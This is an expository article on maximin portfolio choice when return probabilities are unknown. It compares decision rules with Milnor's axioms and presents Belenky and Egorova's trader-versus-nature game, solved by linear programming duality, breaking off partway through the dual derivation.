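# Maximin investment strategies when return distributions are unknown: the trader's guaranteed result as a game against nature

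## Choosing an investment when its probabilities are unknown

A maximin investment strategy is a way of choosing a portfolio without using probabilities. The investor lists the prices that her shares might reach, works out the worst result that each portfolio could bring, and buys the portfolio whose worst result is best. The name is short for "maximise the minimum". The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome depends partly on things outside the chooser's control. Its mathematics comes from game theory, because one can picture the investor as playing against an opponent who sets prices to hurt her. Economists and statisticians call this opponent "nature". The investor's guaranteed result is the least that the maximin portfolio can bring her, whichever of the listed prices nature sets.

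In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, either by calculating the odds, as with dice, or by estimating them from records, as insurers do. He used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can collect a group of similar cases and count. Economists now often call this second kind ambiguity, meaning that the decision-maker cannot assign a single probability distribution to the outcomes. Someone who buys shares in a company with an untried product faces something much closer to ambiguity than to risk.

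Knight thought that the distinction made no difference to conduct in an isolated decision, since a person would turn her opinion into odds and act on them as on any others. Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), found that it did make a difference. He described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People very often prefer a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red to one that pays $100 if it is black. They also very often prefer $100 for "black or yellow" to $100 for "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than black. Yellow pays in both of the second pair of bets, so the second choice suggests that they think black is more likely than red. No probabilities fit both choices. Both popular bets have known chances of winning, one in three for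 red and two in three for black or yellow.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal, since he only asked people about hypothetical bets, but many of them knew the theory well and kept their answers after he showed them that the two conflicted. One was the statistician Leonard Savage, whose own axioms those answers violate. Ellsberg suggested that people give some weight to the worst average payoff among all the distributions they find reasonable, and economists later developed this idea into the theory of multiple priors.

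### Playing against nature

Caution makes sense in a zero-sum game because one player's loss is the other's gain, so the opponent benefits from finding the move that hurts most. The statistician Abraham Wald applied the same caution to problems without an opponent. Under his 1950 criterion, as described in *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a statistician ranks each decision rule by its largest expected loss and looks for the one where that loss is smallest. She can often find it by imagining an adversarial nature that searches for the "least favourable" probability distribution, the one that does her the most harm on average. The criterion is called "minimax" because Wald worked with losses, and the same rule applied to gains is called maximin.

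In "Individual Decision Making under Uncertainty", a chapter of their textbook *Games and Decisions*, Luce and Raiffa (1957) thought the picture of a "diabolical Miss Nature" often misleading. In a zero-sum game, each player's cautious strategy is the best reply to the other's, so each has a reason to expect the other to play it. That reason disappears when the opponent is nature, which has no interest in the outcome. Luce and Raiffa did not conclude that maximin is a bad rule, only that its merit has to lie in its conservatism, in settings where conservatism is sensible. The same applies to a small trader on a stock exchange, because prices may ruin her but nobody sets them with her in mind.

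### One share under four rules

Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 130 or 90 when the trader has to sell. She does not know the probability of either price. She invests a fraction *f* of her money, between 0 and 1, and keeps the rest in cash, which earns nothing. For every 100 she owns, she gains 30*f* if the share rises and loses 10*f* if it falls.

Under Wald's maximin rule she considers only the fall and ignores the size of the possible gain. Her worst result is −10*f*, which is greatest at *f* = 0, so she stays out of the market with a guaranteed result of zero. She would stay out even if the higher price were 1,000, or if the lower one were 99.99. Luce and Raiffa report the same complaint about a choice between an option that pays 0 or 100 and another that pays 1 for certain. Maximin selects the certain 1, even when the 1 is reduced to 0.00001 and the 100 is raised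 to a million.

A maximin trader does sometimes invest. Suppose there is a second share, also priced at 100, that will be worth 90 when the first is worth 130, and 130 when the first is worth 90. If she puts half her money in each, she will have 65 + 45 = 110 in either case. She now invests everything and guarantees herself a gain of 10, whereas either share alone could lose her 10. Maximin is useful when this kind of hedging is possible, which requires at least two assets that do not do badly at the same time.

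Under the rule named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, an investor with no reason to think one case more likely than another treats them as equally likely. For the single share, her average gain is then ½ × 30*f* − ½ × 10*f* = 10*f*, which is largest at *f* = 1, so she puts all her money into the share.

Savage proposed in 1951 that she should look at regret, the gap between what she gets and the most she could have got had she known which price was coming. If the share rises, the best choice was *f* = 1, with a gain of 30, so her regret is 30 − 30*f*. If it falls, the best choice was *f* = 0, and her regret is 10*f*. The regret after a rise shrinks as *f* grows and the regret after a fall increases, so the larger of the two is smallest where they meet:

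30 − 30*f* = 10*f*, so *f* = 0.75.

Her regret is then 7.5 per 100 in either case. People still use the rule, partly because it avoids some of maximin's trivial answers, such as investing nothing in our share. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies someone who has to learn from data of unknown quality. It uses regret because, under maximin, nature would supply uninformative data and the learner would ignore them.

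The last of the four rules comes from the Polish-American economist Leonid Hurwicz, who introduced it in a three-page paper of February 1951, according to the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). Each option gets a score, a weighted average of its best and its worst result. Write *a* for the weight on the best. (Some authors, Luce and Raiffa included, put the letter on the worst.) The score of investing *f* is

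*a* × 30*f* − (1 − *a*) × 10*f* = (40*a* − 10)*f*.

The trader's guaranteed result rises with the fraction *f* she invests when *a* exceeds 1/4, so she invests everything. When *a* is below 1/4, the result falls as *f* rises, so she invests nothing. When *a* is exactly 1/4, the result is the same for every fraction, so she has no reason to invest.

Luce and Raiffa suggest that a person find her own weight *a* by settling a simple choice first. Suppose the trader would be just as happy with a certain gain of 5 as with 100 invested in the share. Then 40*a* − 10 = 5, so *a* is 0.375, and with that weight she should buy. However, a trader who thinks the share has a better than one in four chance of rising, and who cares about her average gain, would also buy. Someone watching her could not tell whether she had a probability or a degree of optimism in mind.

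| Rule | Fraction invested | Result per 100 if the share rises | Result per 100 if it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald (maximin) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laplace (equal probabilities) | 1 | +30 | −10 |
| Savage (minimax regret) | 0.75 | +22.5 | −7.5 |
| Hurwicz, *a* above 1/4 | 1 | +30 | −10 |
| Hurwicz, *a* of 1/4 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Milnor's axioms

So the trader may invest nothing, everything or three quarters on the same facts, depending on the rule. In *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 RAND Corporation memorandum published in 1954, the mathematician John Milnor listed ten axioms, or conditions that one might want any rule to meet, and worked out which rules meet which.

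According to Luce and Raiffa, all four rules satisfy six of the ten conditions. Ordering means that the rule ranks all the options, with no cycles. Symmetry means that the labels on the options and cases do not matter. Strong domination means that an option that is better in every case ranks higher. Continuity means that a preference that holds throughout a converging sequence of problems does not reverse in the limit. Linearity means that the ranking does not depend on the unit or zero point of the payoffs. Special row adjunction means that adding an option that some old option equals or beats in every case does not change the ranking of the old options. Each of the other four conditions fails for at least one of the rules.

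Row adjunction extends the last of those conditions to every new option, good or bad, and Savage's rule violates it. Suppose a broker offers the trader a more volatile share, also at 100, that will be worth 160 if the first share rises and 50 if it falls. The best possible gain after a rise is now 60, so the maximum regret is 60 − 22.5 = 37.5 for investing three quarters in the original share and 60 − 30 = 30 for investing fully in it. Savage's rule therefore ranks full investment above three quarters. Without the broker's offer, it ranked three quarters higher, because the maximum regret was 7.5 for three quarters and 10 for full investment.

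Under column linearity, a sum that the trader receives in one of the cases, whatever she has chosen, should not affect her choice. Wald's and Hurwicz's rules both violate this axiom. Suppose an uncle promises her 40 for every 100 she owns if the share falls, however much she has invested. Her results become 30*f* after a rise and 40 − 10*f* after a fall. The smaller of these grows with *f* until *f* = 1, where both equal 30. The maximin trader, who would not buy the share without the promise, now puts all her money in it. So does a trader who uses Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 0.2 on the best case. One can defend the change, since the promise protects her against losses and so makes it reasonable to take more risk. Luce and Raiffa give the arguments on both sides and lean towards the axiom, which they expect most people to accept once they have seen it.

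Laplace's rule violates column duplication, the condition that listing a case twice makes no difference. Suppose the trader distinguishes four reasons why the share might fall to 90: a recession, a lawsuit, a fraud and a failed product. She now has five cases, one rise and four falls, and gives each a probability of one fifth. Her average gain is (30*f* − 40*f*)/5 = −2*f*, so she invests nothing, although the share's price and possible values are the same as before. A defender can reply that she should list only cases that seem equally likely, but that requires the judgement of likelihood she said she could not make.

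Convexity requires that when two options tie, a half-and-half mixture of them ranks no lower than either. Hurwicz's rule can violate this condition. With the same two opposite shares and a weight of 3/4 on the best case, putting all her money in either share scores ¾ × 30 − ¼ × 10 = 20. Putting half in each guarantees 10, so it scores 10. An investor this optimistic rejects diversification even when it removes every chance of loss.

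Milnor also showed that certain groups of these axioms each determine a single rule, or a single family of rules in Hurwicz's case. Every group includes ordering, symmetry and strong domination.

| Rule | Further axioms that single it out | Axioms it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | row adjunction, column linearity | column duplication |
| Wald | continuity, row adjunction, column duplication, convexity | column linearity |
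| Hurwicz | continuity, linearity, row adjunction, column duplication | column linearity, convexity |
| Savage | continuity, special row adjunction, column linearity, column duplication, convexity | row adjunction |

Therefore, no rule can satisfy all ten. A rule that did would satisfy the five that only Laplace's rule satisfies together, so it would be Laplace's rule, which violates column duplication.

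Maximin is an extreme rule, but it can be derived from conditions that look mild. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) outlines Milnor's proof in three steps. First, symmetry and row adjunction establish that only the list of an option's payoffs matters, not which case brings which payoff. The second step is that only the best and worst payoffs count, and the 2020 post on Hurwicz gives an argument for it. Compare a portfolio with payoffs (−10, −10, 30) in three cases with another whose payoffs are (30, 30, −10). Each portfolio pays the same in the first case as in the second, so these two cases can be merged, leaving (−10, 30) and (30, −10). These differ only in order, so the portfolios tie. Reordering the second portfolio's payoffs shows that (−10, −10, 30) also ties with (−10, 30, 30). Any portfolio between these two, such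 as (−10, 5, 30), must then tie with them as well.

The portfolios (−10, −10, 30) and (−10, 30, −10) tie, so by convexity an equal mix of the two, (−10, 10, 10), ranks no lower than either. It also ranks no higher, because (−10, 30, 30) is at least as good in every case and ties with the original two. So when the worst payoff is −10, a best payoff of 30 is worth no more than a best payoff of 10. Repeating the argument shows that 10 is worth no more than 0, 0 no more than −5, and so on towards −10. By continuity, the best payoff has no effect on the ranking.

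A trader who accepts these axioms must be indifferent between (−10, −10, 30) and (−10, 30, 30), which looks wrong because the second is better in one case and worse in none. According to the blog post, the axioms contradict one another if she insists on preferring the second. Luce and Raiffa would let her discard such inferior options before applying maximin, which seems practical, although the rule then loses continuity.

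Puppe and Schlag noticed that Milnor's proof also assumes that any payoff could occur in any case. If the payoffs available in the good case and those available in the bad case overlap at no more than one point, the same axioms are consistent with a rule that ignores the bad case entirely. This applies to a trader with one share and some cash, whose gain is between 0 and 30 if the share rises and between −10 and 0 if it falls. Milnor's axioms therefore give her no particular reason to stay out of the market unless she also has views about payoffs that are not available to her. The problem disappears if she can also trade the second, opposite share, since each case can then bring anything from −10 to 30.

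### What a mean-variance investor has to know

Standard portfolio theory avoids all this by assuming that the investor has probabilities. In Harry Markowitz's 1952 mean-variance theory, she looks for the portfolio with the highest average return for a given variance, a measure of how widely returns scatter around their average. She needs the average return and variance of every share, and a covariance for every pair, which measures how far the two move together. For 100 shares, that means 100 averages, 100 variances and 4,950 covariances. For our single share, she needs only the probability of a rise. If it is one half, the share has an average gain of 10 per 100 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20, and she can decide how much of that scatter to accept. If it is one fifth, the share has an average loss of 2 and she should not buy it. A trader under ambiguity does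 not have this probability, so she cannot calculate the average or the variance.

In *Two Approaches to Modeling the Interaction of Small and Medium Price-Taking Traders* (2016), Alexander Belenky and Lyudmila Egorova, both of the Higher School of Economics in Russia, object that Markowitz's model and others like it assume the trader knows the distribution of future prices, whereas in practice people know its parameters only approximately. They consider price-taking traders, whose orders are too small to move prices. The trader has to provide only the regions in which she expects the prices of groups of shares to lie. Belenky and Egorova then treat her dealings with the exchange as a two-player game in which the exchange plays the role of nature.

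## The trader's choices, nature's choices and the payoff

Belenky and Egorova's game lasts one period, which could be a day or a month. The trader buys shares today, at time *t*, and the payoff is their value at the next moment, *t* + 1. The trader tries to maximize this value, and nature tries to minimize it.

### What the trader may choose

The trader sorts the securities that interest her into those she expects to rise, those she expects to fall and those whose direction she cannot predict. She estimates that she is right about the first group with probability *p*⁺ and about the second with probability *p*⁻, both above 0.5. For the third group, she assigns a probability of 0.5 each to a rise and to no rise.

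Belenky and Egorova assume that all the securities in a group move in the same direction. If the trader puts shares in a bank, an airline and a brewer in the group she expects to rise, either all three rise or none of them does.

Her strategy is a list of whole numbers of shares to buy, one for each security, subject to linear constraints such as a budget. In Belenky and Egorova's own example there are two securities. Security 1 costs 100 dollars and she expects it to rise, with *p*⁺ = 0.6. Security 2 costs 50 dollars and she expects it to fall, with *p*⁻ = 0.7. She has 10,000 dollars, and her broker will lend her securities worth up to half that sum. She borrows 100 shares of security 2 and sells them for 5,000 dollars. This is a short sale, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. If she then buys *x*₁ shares of security 1 and *x*₂ of security 2,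 her constraints are

100*x*₁ + 50*x*₂ ≤ 15,000, with *x*₁ and *x*₂ at least 0.

The short sale appears only as the extra 5,000 dollars in the budget. The trader returns the borrowed shares some time after *t* + 1, so the payoff does not include the debt of shares.

The trader considers buying security 2 even though she expects it to fall, because a forecast of a price's direction does not give the size of the change. Belenky and Egorova describe a 10-dollar share that will end between 10 and 12 dollars with probability 0.6, between 2 and 10 with probability 0.2, and at 10 with probability 0.2. If every price within a range is equally likely (an assumption from their other model), the average price is 0.6 × 11 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 9.80 dollars, so the share will probably rise but loses money on average. They also describe a 100-dollar share that will probably fall but has an average future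 price of 103 dollars. The trader may therefore buy from any of the groups, paying with her own cash, a loan or the proceeds of short sales.

### What nature may choose

Nature chooses the prices at *t* + 1. For each group, the trader describes two sets of prices from which nature may choose, called uncertainty sets. One applies if her forecast for the group is right and the other if it is wrong. Each is a polyhedron, a set of points described by finitely many linear equations and inequalities. In the example, each is an interval.

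| Security | Price today | Range if the forecast is right | Range if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (she expects a rise) | 100 | 100 to 115 | 75 to 100 |
| 2 (she expects a fall) | 50 | 35 to 50 | 50 to 65 |

Polyhedra also let her link the prices within a group. Suppose the rising group contains two airlines, both at 100, and either could drop to 75 if she is wrong. She doubts that both would drop that far at once, so she adds the condition that the two prices total at least 160. Ten shares of each are then worth at least 1,600, compared with only 1,500 if she used a separate range for each price.

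She cannot link prices across groups in this way, because nature chooses from each polyhedron independently. If she has an oil producer in the rising group and an airline in the falling group, she cannot rule out that both reach their lowest prices together.

### The payoff

Take the rising group first. Write *x*⁺ for the list of shares she buys from it, *y*⁺ for the list of prices if she is right and *z*⁺ for the list if she is wrong. The value of her shares is the number of each multiplied by its price, added up, which mathematicians write as ⟨*x*⁺, *y*⁺⟩ or ⟨*x*⁺, *z*⁺⟩. Whether she is right or wrong, nature picks the prices that make this value smallest. Belenky and Egorova weight the two worst values by their probabilities:

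*p*⁺ × min ⟨*x*⁺, *y*⁺⟩ + (1 − *p*⁺) × min ⟨*x*⁺, *z*⁺⟩.

They do the same for the other two groups and add the three results. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so this step holds whether or not the groups tend to rise and fall together.

The total now contains six separate minimums, two for each group. Since nature chooses each price list independently, adding the six smallest values gives the same number as minimising the whole sum at once. One can therefore join all the price lists into a single list *w*, collect the probabilities in a matrix *D*, and write the trader's problem as

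max over *x* of [ min over *w* of ⟨*x*, *Dw*⟩ ].

The list *w* contains two prices for every security, although only one of the two can happen. The list is best thought of as nature's plan, which sets each security's price if the trader is right and its price if she is wrong.

For the two securities in the example, *D* has one row for each security and one column for each price in the plan:

| | *y*₁ (right) | *z*₁ (wrong) | *y*₂ (right) | *z*₂ (wrong) |
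|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Each entry multiplies the shares in its row by the price in its column, so that

⟨*x*, *Dw*⟩ = 0.6*x*₁*y*₁ + 0.4*x*₁*z*₁ + 0.7*x*₂*y*₂ + 0.3*x*₂*z*₂.

The zeros appear because the price of one security does not affect the value of the other. The function is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the shares for fixed prices and linear in the prices for fixed shares.

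Suppose she buys 60 shares of security 1 and 40 of security 2, for 8,000 dollars. Nature does the most harm by setting every price at the bottom of its range, so *y*₁ = 100, *z*₁ = 75, *y*₂ = 35 and *z*₂ = 50. The payoff is 3,600 + 1,800 + 980 + 600 = 6,980 dollars. If every price were at the top of its range, the payoff would be 8,720 dollars.

When the trader gives each security its own range, as here, assuming that a group moves as one does not affect the payoff, because the average is a sum over individual securities. The assumption matters once she links prices within a group. The airlines' minimum total of 160 applies to the case where she is wrong about both airlines at the same time.

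### Probabilities for directions, none for prices

In Knight's terms, the trader faces risk about the direction of prices and ambiguity about how far they will move. She averages over the possible directions and assumes the worst about the size of the move.

Security 1 shows how much the probabilities contribute. A trader who applied Wald's maximin rule to the whole range from 75 to 115 would value each share at 75. If her forecast has a probability *p* of being right, the hybrid value is 100*p* + 75(1 − *p*), or 75 + 25*p*, which is 90 at *p* = 0.6. Even if she were certain of her forecast, she would value the share at only 100, today's price, because the range for a correct forecast starts there and nature will choose a rise of zero. A rise can add to her valuation only if she forecasts a minimum size for it.

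The hybrid can also lead to a different choice from Wald's rule. For the two opposite shares, both at 100, a trader following Wald's rule splits her money and guarantees herself 110. Now suppose she thinks that the first share will rise, and the second fall, with probability 0.6. She puts them in the rising and falling groups, with prices of exactly 130 and 90. The first scores 0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 90 = 114 and the second 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 130 = 106, so she puts everything into the first share, for a payoff of 114, and has a 40% chance of ending with 90. Splitting her money would still remove all the risk, but it scores only 110, since an average does not depend on whether two shares fall together. The payoff in this game protects her against bad price levels but not against a wrong forecast.

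### Why the players' choices must be independent

Belenky and Egorova call the two players' strategy sets disjoint, meaning that neither player's choice affects which choices are open to the other. The trader's budget depends on today's prices, which she already knows, and nature's price ranges do not depend on how many shares she orders. The second condition is reasonable for a price-taking trader, but it would fail for a large fund whose orders moved prices, because nature's price ranges would then depend on the size of the order.

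Games of the second sort have connected strategies, which the players cannot choose independently. Belenky compares the two sorts in *Two Classes of Games on Polyhedral Sets in Systems Economic Studies* (2014). The paper's applications include a railway setting its tariffs against competitors and a power plant choosing its output when demand is uncertain.

Whether the strategies are connected or disjoint matters mainly for computation. *A 2-person game on a polyhedral set of connected strategies* (Belenky, 1997) studies a zero-sum game whose payoff is a bilinear function plus two linear ones. When the strategies are connected, finding the maximin requires quadratic programming, which optimises a function containing products of variables. Linear programming is enough when they are disjoint, at least if the trader can buy fractions of a share.

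The method for the disjoint case is much older than its use on the stock market. Belenky worked it out in Moscow, and English editions of his early papers spell his name Belen'kii. Belen'kii (1980), in *Finding saddle points on convex polyhedrons in problems of minimax optimization*, looked for the maximin of

⟨*c*, *x*⟩ + ⟨*x*, *Dy*⟩ + ⟨*q*, *y*⟩,

where *x* and *y* come from separate polyhedra, and reduced the problem to linear programming. (He wrote *p* where this formula has *c*.) The application he had in mind was planning. Belen'kii (1981), in *Minimax scheduling problems with linear constraints and methods of their solution*, gave examples from industry, transport and agriculture. In planning problems of this kind, a planner chooses *x* before she knows *y*, and wants a plan that holds up if *y* turns out badly.

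He and Egorova applied the method to share trading in 2015, in *An Approach to Forming and Managing a Portfolio of Financial Securities* and a Russian preprint. Their 2016 paper added futures and options. The trader's game described so far is the 1980 problem without its two linear terms, ⟨*c*, *x*⟩ and ⟨*q*, *y*⟩. Both terms reappear when she already owns shares or trades in futures.

### Shares she already owns

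A trader who is willing to sell any of the shares she already owns can treat her portfolio as cash at today's prices and play the same game with a larger budget. For a trader who wants to keep certain shares, Belenky and Egorova add a term ⟨*q*, *w*⟩ to the payoff, where *q* lists the numbers of shares she keeps, multiplied by the probabilities. If she keeps 20 shares of security 1, the extra term is 0.6 × 20 × *y*₁ + 0.4 × 20 × *z*₁, or 12*y*₁ + 8*z*₁.

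This term involves prices but not new purchases. It can still change what she buys when she has linked the prices of different securities. When every security has its own range, the worst price of each is the bottom of its range whatever she owns, so her old shares add a constant and don't affect her choice.

In the two-airline example, when the trader's forecast is wrong, each price is between 75 and 100 and the two prices total at least 160. She owns 10 shares of the first airline and wants 5 more shares of either. With 15 shares of the first, her worst value is 15 × 75 = 1,125. With 10 of the first and 5 of the second, nature pushes the first down to 75, but the second must then be at least 85, so her worst value is 750 + 425 = 1,175. She should buy the second airline, although the two would be equally good if she owned no shares already.

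### Futures

A futures contract commits the trader to buy goods at a later date for a price *K* fixed now. If storing the goods costs *c* and the market price turns out to be *s*, she gains *s* − *K* − *c* per contract. Belenky and Egorova therefore use the same bilinear payoff as before and subtract *K* + *c* for every contract she buys. The subtracted term is linear in her own choice, like the first term of the 1980 problem.

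The payoff is biased towards shares when the trader can buy both shares and futures, because it counts the full value of a share but only the profit on a contract. Suppose a futures contract on security 1 has *K* = 100 and there are no storage costs. The average worst price is 90, so each contract adds −10 to the payoff and each share adds 90. The difference arises because the 100 dollars she pays for a share appear in her budget but not in the payoff. A trader who followed the formula would spend her whole budget on shares and never buy this contract, even though both expose her to the same price changes.

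### Options

A call option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a fixed price, the strike. She pays a premium for this right. If the market price ends below the strike, she lets the option lapse and loses only the premium.

In their other model, where prices have known distributions, Belenky and Egorova limit the buyer's loss to the premium. In the game they drop this floor and treat options like futures, so the buyer's payoff is *s* − *K* minus the premium, however low *s* is. They justify this by saying that the trader should only buy and keep options whose expected profit is not negative. This does not justify dropping the floor, because the expected profit depends on whether the floor is there.

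Suppose the trader is willing to say that, if she is right about security 1, its price will reach at least 110. She can buy a call with a strike of 100 for a premium of 4. If she is right, the worst price is 110 and she gains 6. If she is wrong, the price may fall to 75, and she lets the option lapse and loses 4. With weights of 0.6 on being right and 0.4 on being wrong, her payoff should be 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2, so the option is worth buying. If the formula leaves out the floor, being wrong costs her 29, because she has to pay 100 for something worth 75 on top of the premium. Her payoff becomes 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 29 = −8, and she turns the option down. This error is largest when prices can fall a long way, which is when a cautious trader most wants to limit her losses.

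Belenky and Egorova could have kept both the floor and their method by letting nature choose the option's payout *u* alongside the price *s*, subject to *u* ≥ 0 and *u* ≥ *s* − 100. Nature would make the payout as small as possible, so it would set *u* to the larger of 0 and *s* − 100, which is the option's actual payout. The conditions are linear, so nature's set would still be a polyhedron and the payoff would still be bilinear. The change adds only one variable and two inequalities for each option in each direction.

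The formula needs a further change for put options, which give a right to sell. In it, a higher market price always helps the buyer, which is correct for a call. The holder of a put gains when the price falls, so the signs of the price and the strike would have to be reversed.

### Where the direction probabilities come from

The payoff depends on *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, so the trader needs evidence for their values. Belenky and Egorova propose that she take a test before trading. A program shows her a stretch of a security's past prices, and she predicts whether the next price is higher or lower. The program then repeats this with other stretches of the same length, chosen at random. If the trials are independent and the conditions stay the same, the share of correct answers estimates her probability of being right.

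In a second round, she trades on paper through a series of consecutive prices, choosing how many shares to buy or sell each time. This shows whether she keeps up her success rate and how much she would have earned. Belenky and Egorova suggest that people who show no ability should stay out of the market. They also accept that someone may do well on the test and less well in real trading.

They do not say how many forecasts she needs. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, has a formula for this kind of question. Suppose that a person who is only guessing, and so is right half the time, should have at most a 5% chance of passing, and that a person with a true success rate of *p* should have an 80% chance. The number of forecasts must then be at least

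*N* = [ (1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5) ]².

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. For *p* = 0.6, the numerator is 0.8225 + 0.4125 = 1.235. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 152.5, so she needs 153 forecasts. For *p* = 0.52, the numerator is nearly the same, at 1.243, but the denominator is 0.02, so she needs about 3,860 forecasts.

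| True success rate | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 153 |
| 0.56 | about 430 |
| 0.52 | about 3,860 |

NIST also gives a small correction, needed because the number of correct answers is always whole. It adds 10 forecasts to the first row and 50 to the last, bringing the last row to about 3,900.

A test of 153 forecasts is practical. If each forecast uses a separate stretch of 20 trading days, the test needs about 12 years of daily prices. The stretches must not overlap, because one could then reveal the answer to another. A test of 3,860 forecasts would need more than 300 years. The trader could switch to hourly prices, but that would test her ability to forecast the next hour rather than the next day. She may also remember how a well-known share behaved, which would make her look more skilled than she is.

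Passing the test also does not establish the value of *p*. If she gets 60% of 153 forecasts right, the usual 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points each way, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 68%. Over that range, the value of a share of security 1 varies between 88 and 92.

The trader builds her portfolio from securities on which she has passed the test, but she can pass by luck. If she has no skill and takes the test on 20 securities, she will pass on one on average, and she has a 64% chance of passing on at least one. She will then trade that security with a *p* above 0.5 that is due to luck. Another problem is that the test measures her success on a single security, while the game requires the probability that a whole group moves as she predicts.

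Professional forecasters' records give some idea of what success rates are realistic. Belenky and Egorova write that analysts are right in about 50% of cases, citing Penikas and Proskurin's *How Well do Analysts Predict Stock Prices* (2013) among others, but that paper found that 56.8% of recommendations to buy or sell Russian shares were profitable. A profitable recommendation is not quite the same as a correct forecast of direction on a fixed date, and in a rising market many buy recommendations will make money without any skill. A study of Russian analysts' forecasts for 2012, described on the website of HSE, Belenky and Egorova's university, measured accuracy in predicting direction and found that it was 56% at most.

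An analyst at that level would need about 430 forecasts to have a good chance of passing the test. With *p* = 0.56, a share of security 1 contributes 89 to the payoff, compared with 90 at the 0.6 that Belenky and Egorova assume. The trader in their example also expects to be right about security 2 seven times out of ten, far better than the best result among those analysts.

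## Solving the game by linear programming

A linear programme maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. The trader's budget constraint is linear in the numbers of shares she buys, and the limits on nature's prices are linear in those prices. Her problem is still not a linear programme, because she maximises the smallest payoff nature can bring about, which need not be linear in her shares.

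A portfolio's worst value is not always linear in the number of shares held. For example, the prices of the two linked airlines total at least 160 when the trader is wrong about them, and nature does the most harm by setting the airline the trader owns more of at 75 and the other at 85. With *a* shares of the first and *b* of the second, her worst value is the smaller of 75*a* + 85*b* and 85*a* + 75*b*. Twenty shares of either airline alone are worth at least 1,500, while ten of each are worth at least 1,600. If the worst value were linear, ten of each would also have a floor of 1,500, because that portfolio is halfway between the other two.

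To make this case linear again, we can add a variable *v*, require it to be no larger than 75*a* + 85*b* and no larger than 85*a* + 75*b*, and maximise *v*, which then equals the worst value. This works for any bounded polyhedron, because a linear function always reaches its minimum at a corner, so one inequality per corner is enough. But there may be too many corners. With 50 securities and a separate range for each price, nature's plan contains 100 prices. Each can be at the top or the bottom of its range, which makes 2¹⁰⁰ corners, more than 10³⁰. Belenky and Egorova instead use duality, which needs only one new variable for each of nature's constraints, or 200 in this case.

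### Turning nature's minimum into a maximum

Suppose for now that the trader has settled on 60 shares of security 1 and 40 of security 2. Nature then has to minimise

36*y*₁ + 24*z*₁ + 28*y*₂ + 12*z*₂

within the price ranges. This is a linear programme, and its minimum is the 6,980 dollars found earlier.

The trader can arrive at the same number by looking for a floor, a figure she can prove the payoff will not fall below. She multiplies each of nature's constraints by a weight of zero or more and adds the results. Nature must keep *y*₁ at 100 or above, so 36*y*₁ is at least 3,600. Similarly, 24*z*₁ is at least 1,800, 28*y*₂ at least 980 and 12*z*₂ at least 600, so the total is at least 6,980. Since nature can reach 6,980, no choice of weights could prove a higher floor.

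The weights are harder to find when prices are linked. Suppose the trader owns 20 shares of the first airline and 10 of the second, worth 20*z*₁ + 10*z*₂ if she is wrong. She multiplies the constraints *z*₁ + *z*₂ ≥ 160 and *z*₁ ≥ 75 by 10 each and adds them. Her shares are therefore worth at least 1,600 + 750 = 2,350, and nature reaches this minimum with prices of 75 and 85.

To write this for any portfolio, list nature's constraints as *Aw* ≥ *b*, with one row of the matrix *A* and one number in *b* for each constraint. (An upper limit such as *y*₁ ≤ 115 becomes −*y*₁ ≥ −115.) Let *h* be the trader's list of weights. Adding up the weighted constraints gives *hAw* ≥ ⟨*b*, *h*⟩. The portfolio is worth ⟨*x*, *Dw*⟩, where *D* is the matrix of probabilities. Prices are never negative, so the portfolio is worth at least *hAw* as long as no price has a larger coefficient in *hA* than in *xD*.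 Putting the two together,

⟨*x*, *Dw*⟩ ≥ *hAw* ≥ ⟨*b*, *h*⟩.

Every permitted list of weights therefore gives a floor, a fact known as weak duality. The strong duality theorem of linear programming adds that the highest floor equals the lowest payoff nature can reach:

min over *w* of ⟨*x*, *Dw*⟩ = max over *h* of ⟨*b*, *h*⟩, where *h* ≥ 0 and *hA* ≤ *xD*.

The trader was looking for the portfolio with the largest minimum. She can now look for the portfolio and the weights with the largest floor, and choose both at once:

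maximise ⟨*b*, *h*⟩ over *x* and *h*, subject to *hA* ≤ *xD*, *Bx* ≥ *d*, *x* ≥ 0 and *h* ≥ 0.

Here *Bx* ≥ *d* represents her own constraints, such as the budget. The problem no longer contains the unknown prices or their products with the shares. It is linear in *x* and *h* because *D* contains only known probabilities.

The step requires the two players to choose independently. If nature's price limits changed with the size of the trader's order, *b* would depend on *x*, and ⟨*b*, *h*⟩ would contain products of shares and weights. Games with connected strategies therefore lead to quadratic programming.

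If the trader wants to keep shares she already owns, the extra term ⟨*q*, *w*⟩ in her payoff changes the constraint on the weights to *hA* ≤ *xD* + *q*. For futures, she subtracts their fixed costs from the quantity she maximises.

### The dual pair and the saddle point

One can repeat the whole argument from nature's side. Against known prices, the trader's choice of shares is an ordinary linear programme, and its dual puts a ceiling on what she can get. If no security is worth more than 90 cents for each dollar of its cost, for example, then 15,000 dollars cannot buy a portfolio worth more than 13,500. Nature looks for the prices with the lowest ceiling. With *u* for the weights on the trader's constraints, nature's programme is

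minimise ⟨−*d*, *u*⟩ over *w* and *u*, subject to *uB* ≤ −*Dw*, *Aw* ≥ *b*, *w* ≥ 0 and *u* ≥ 0.

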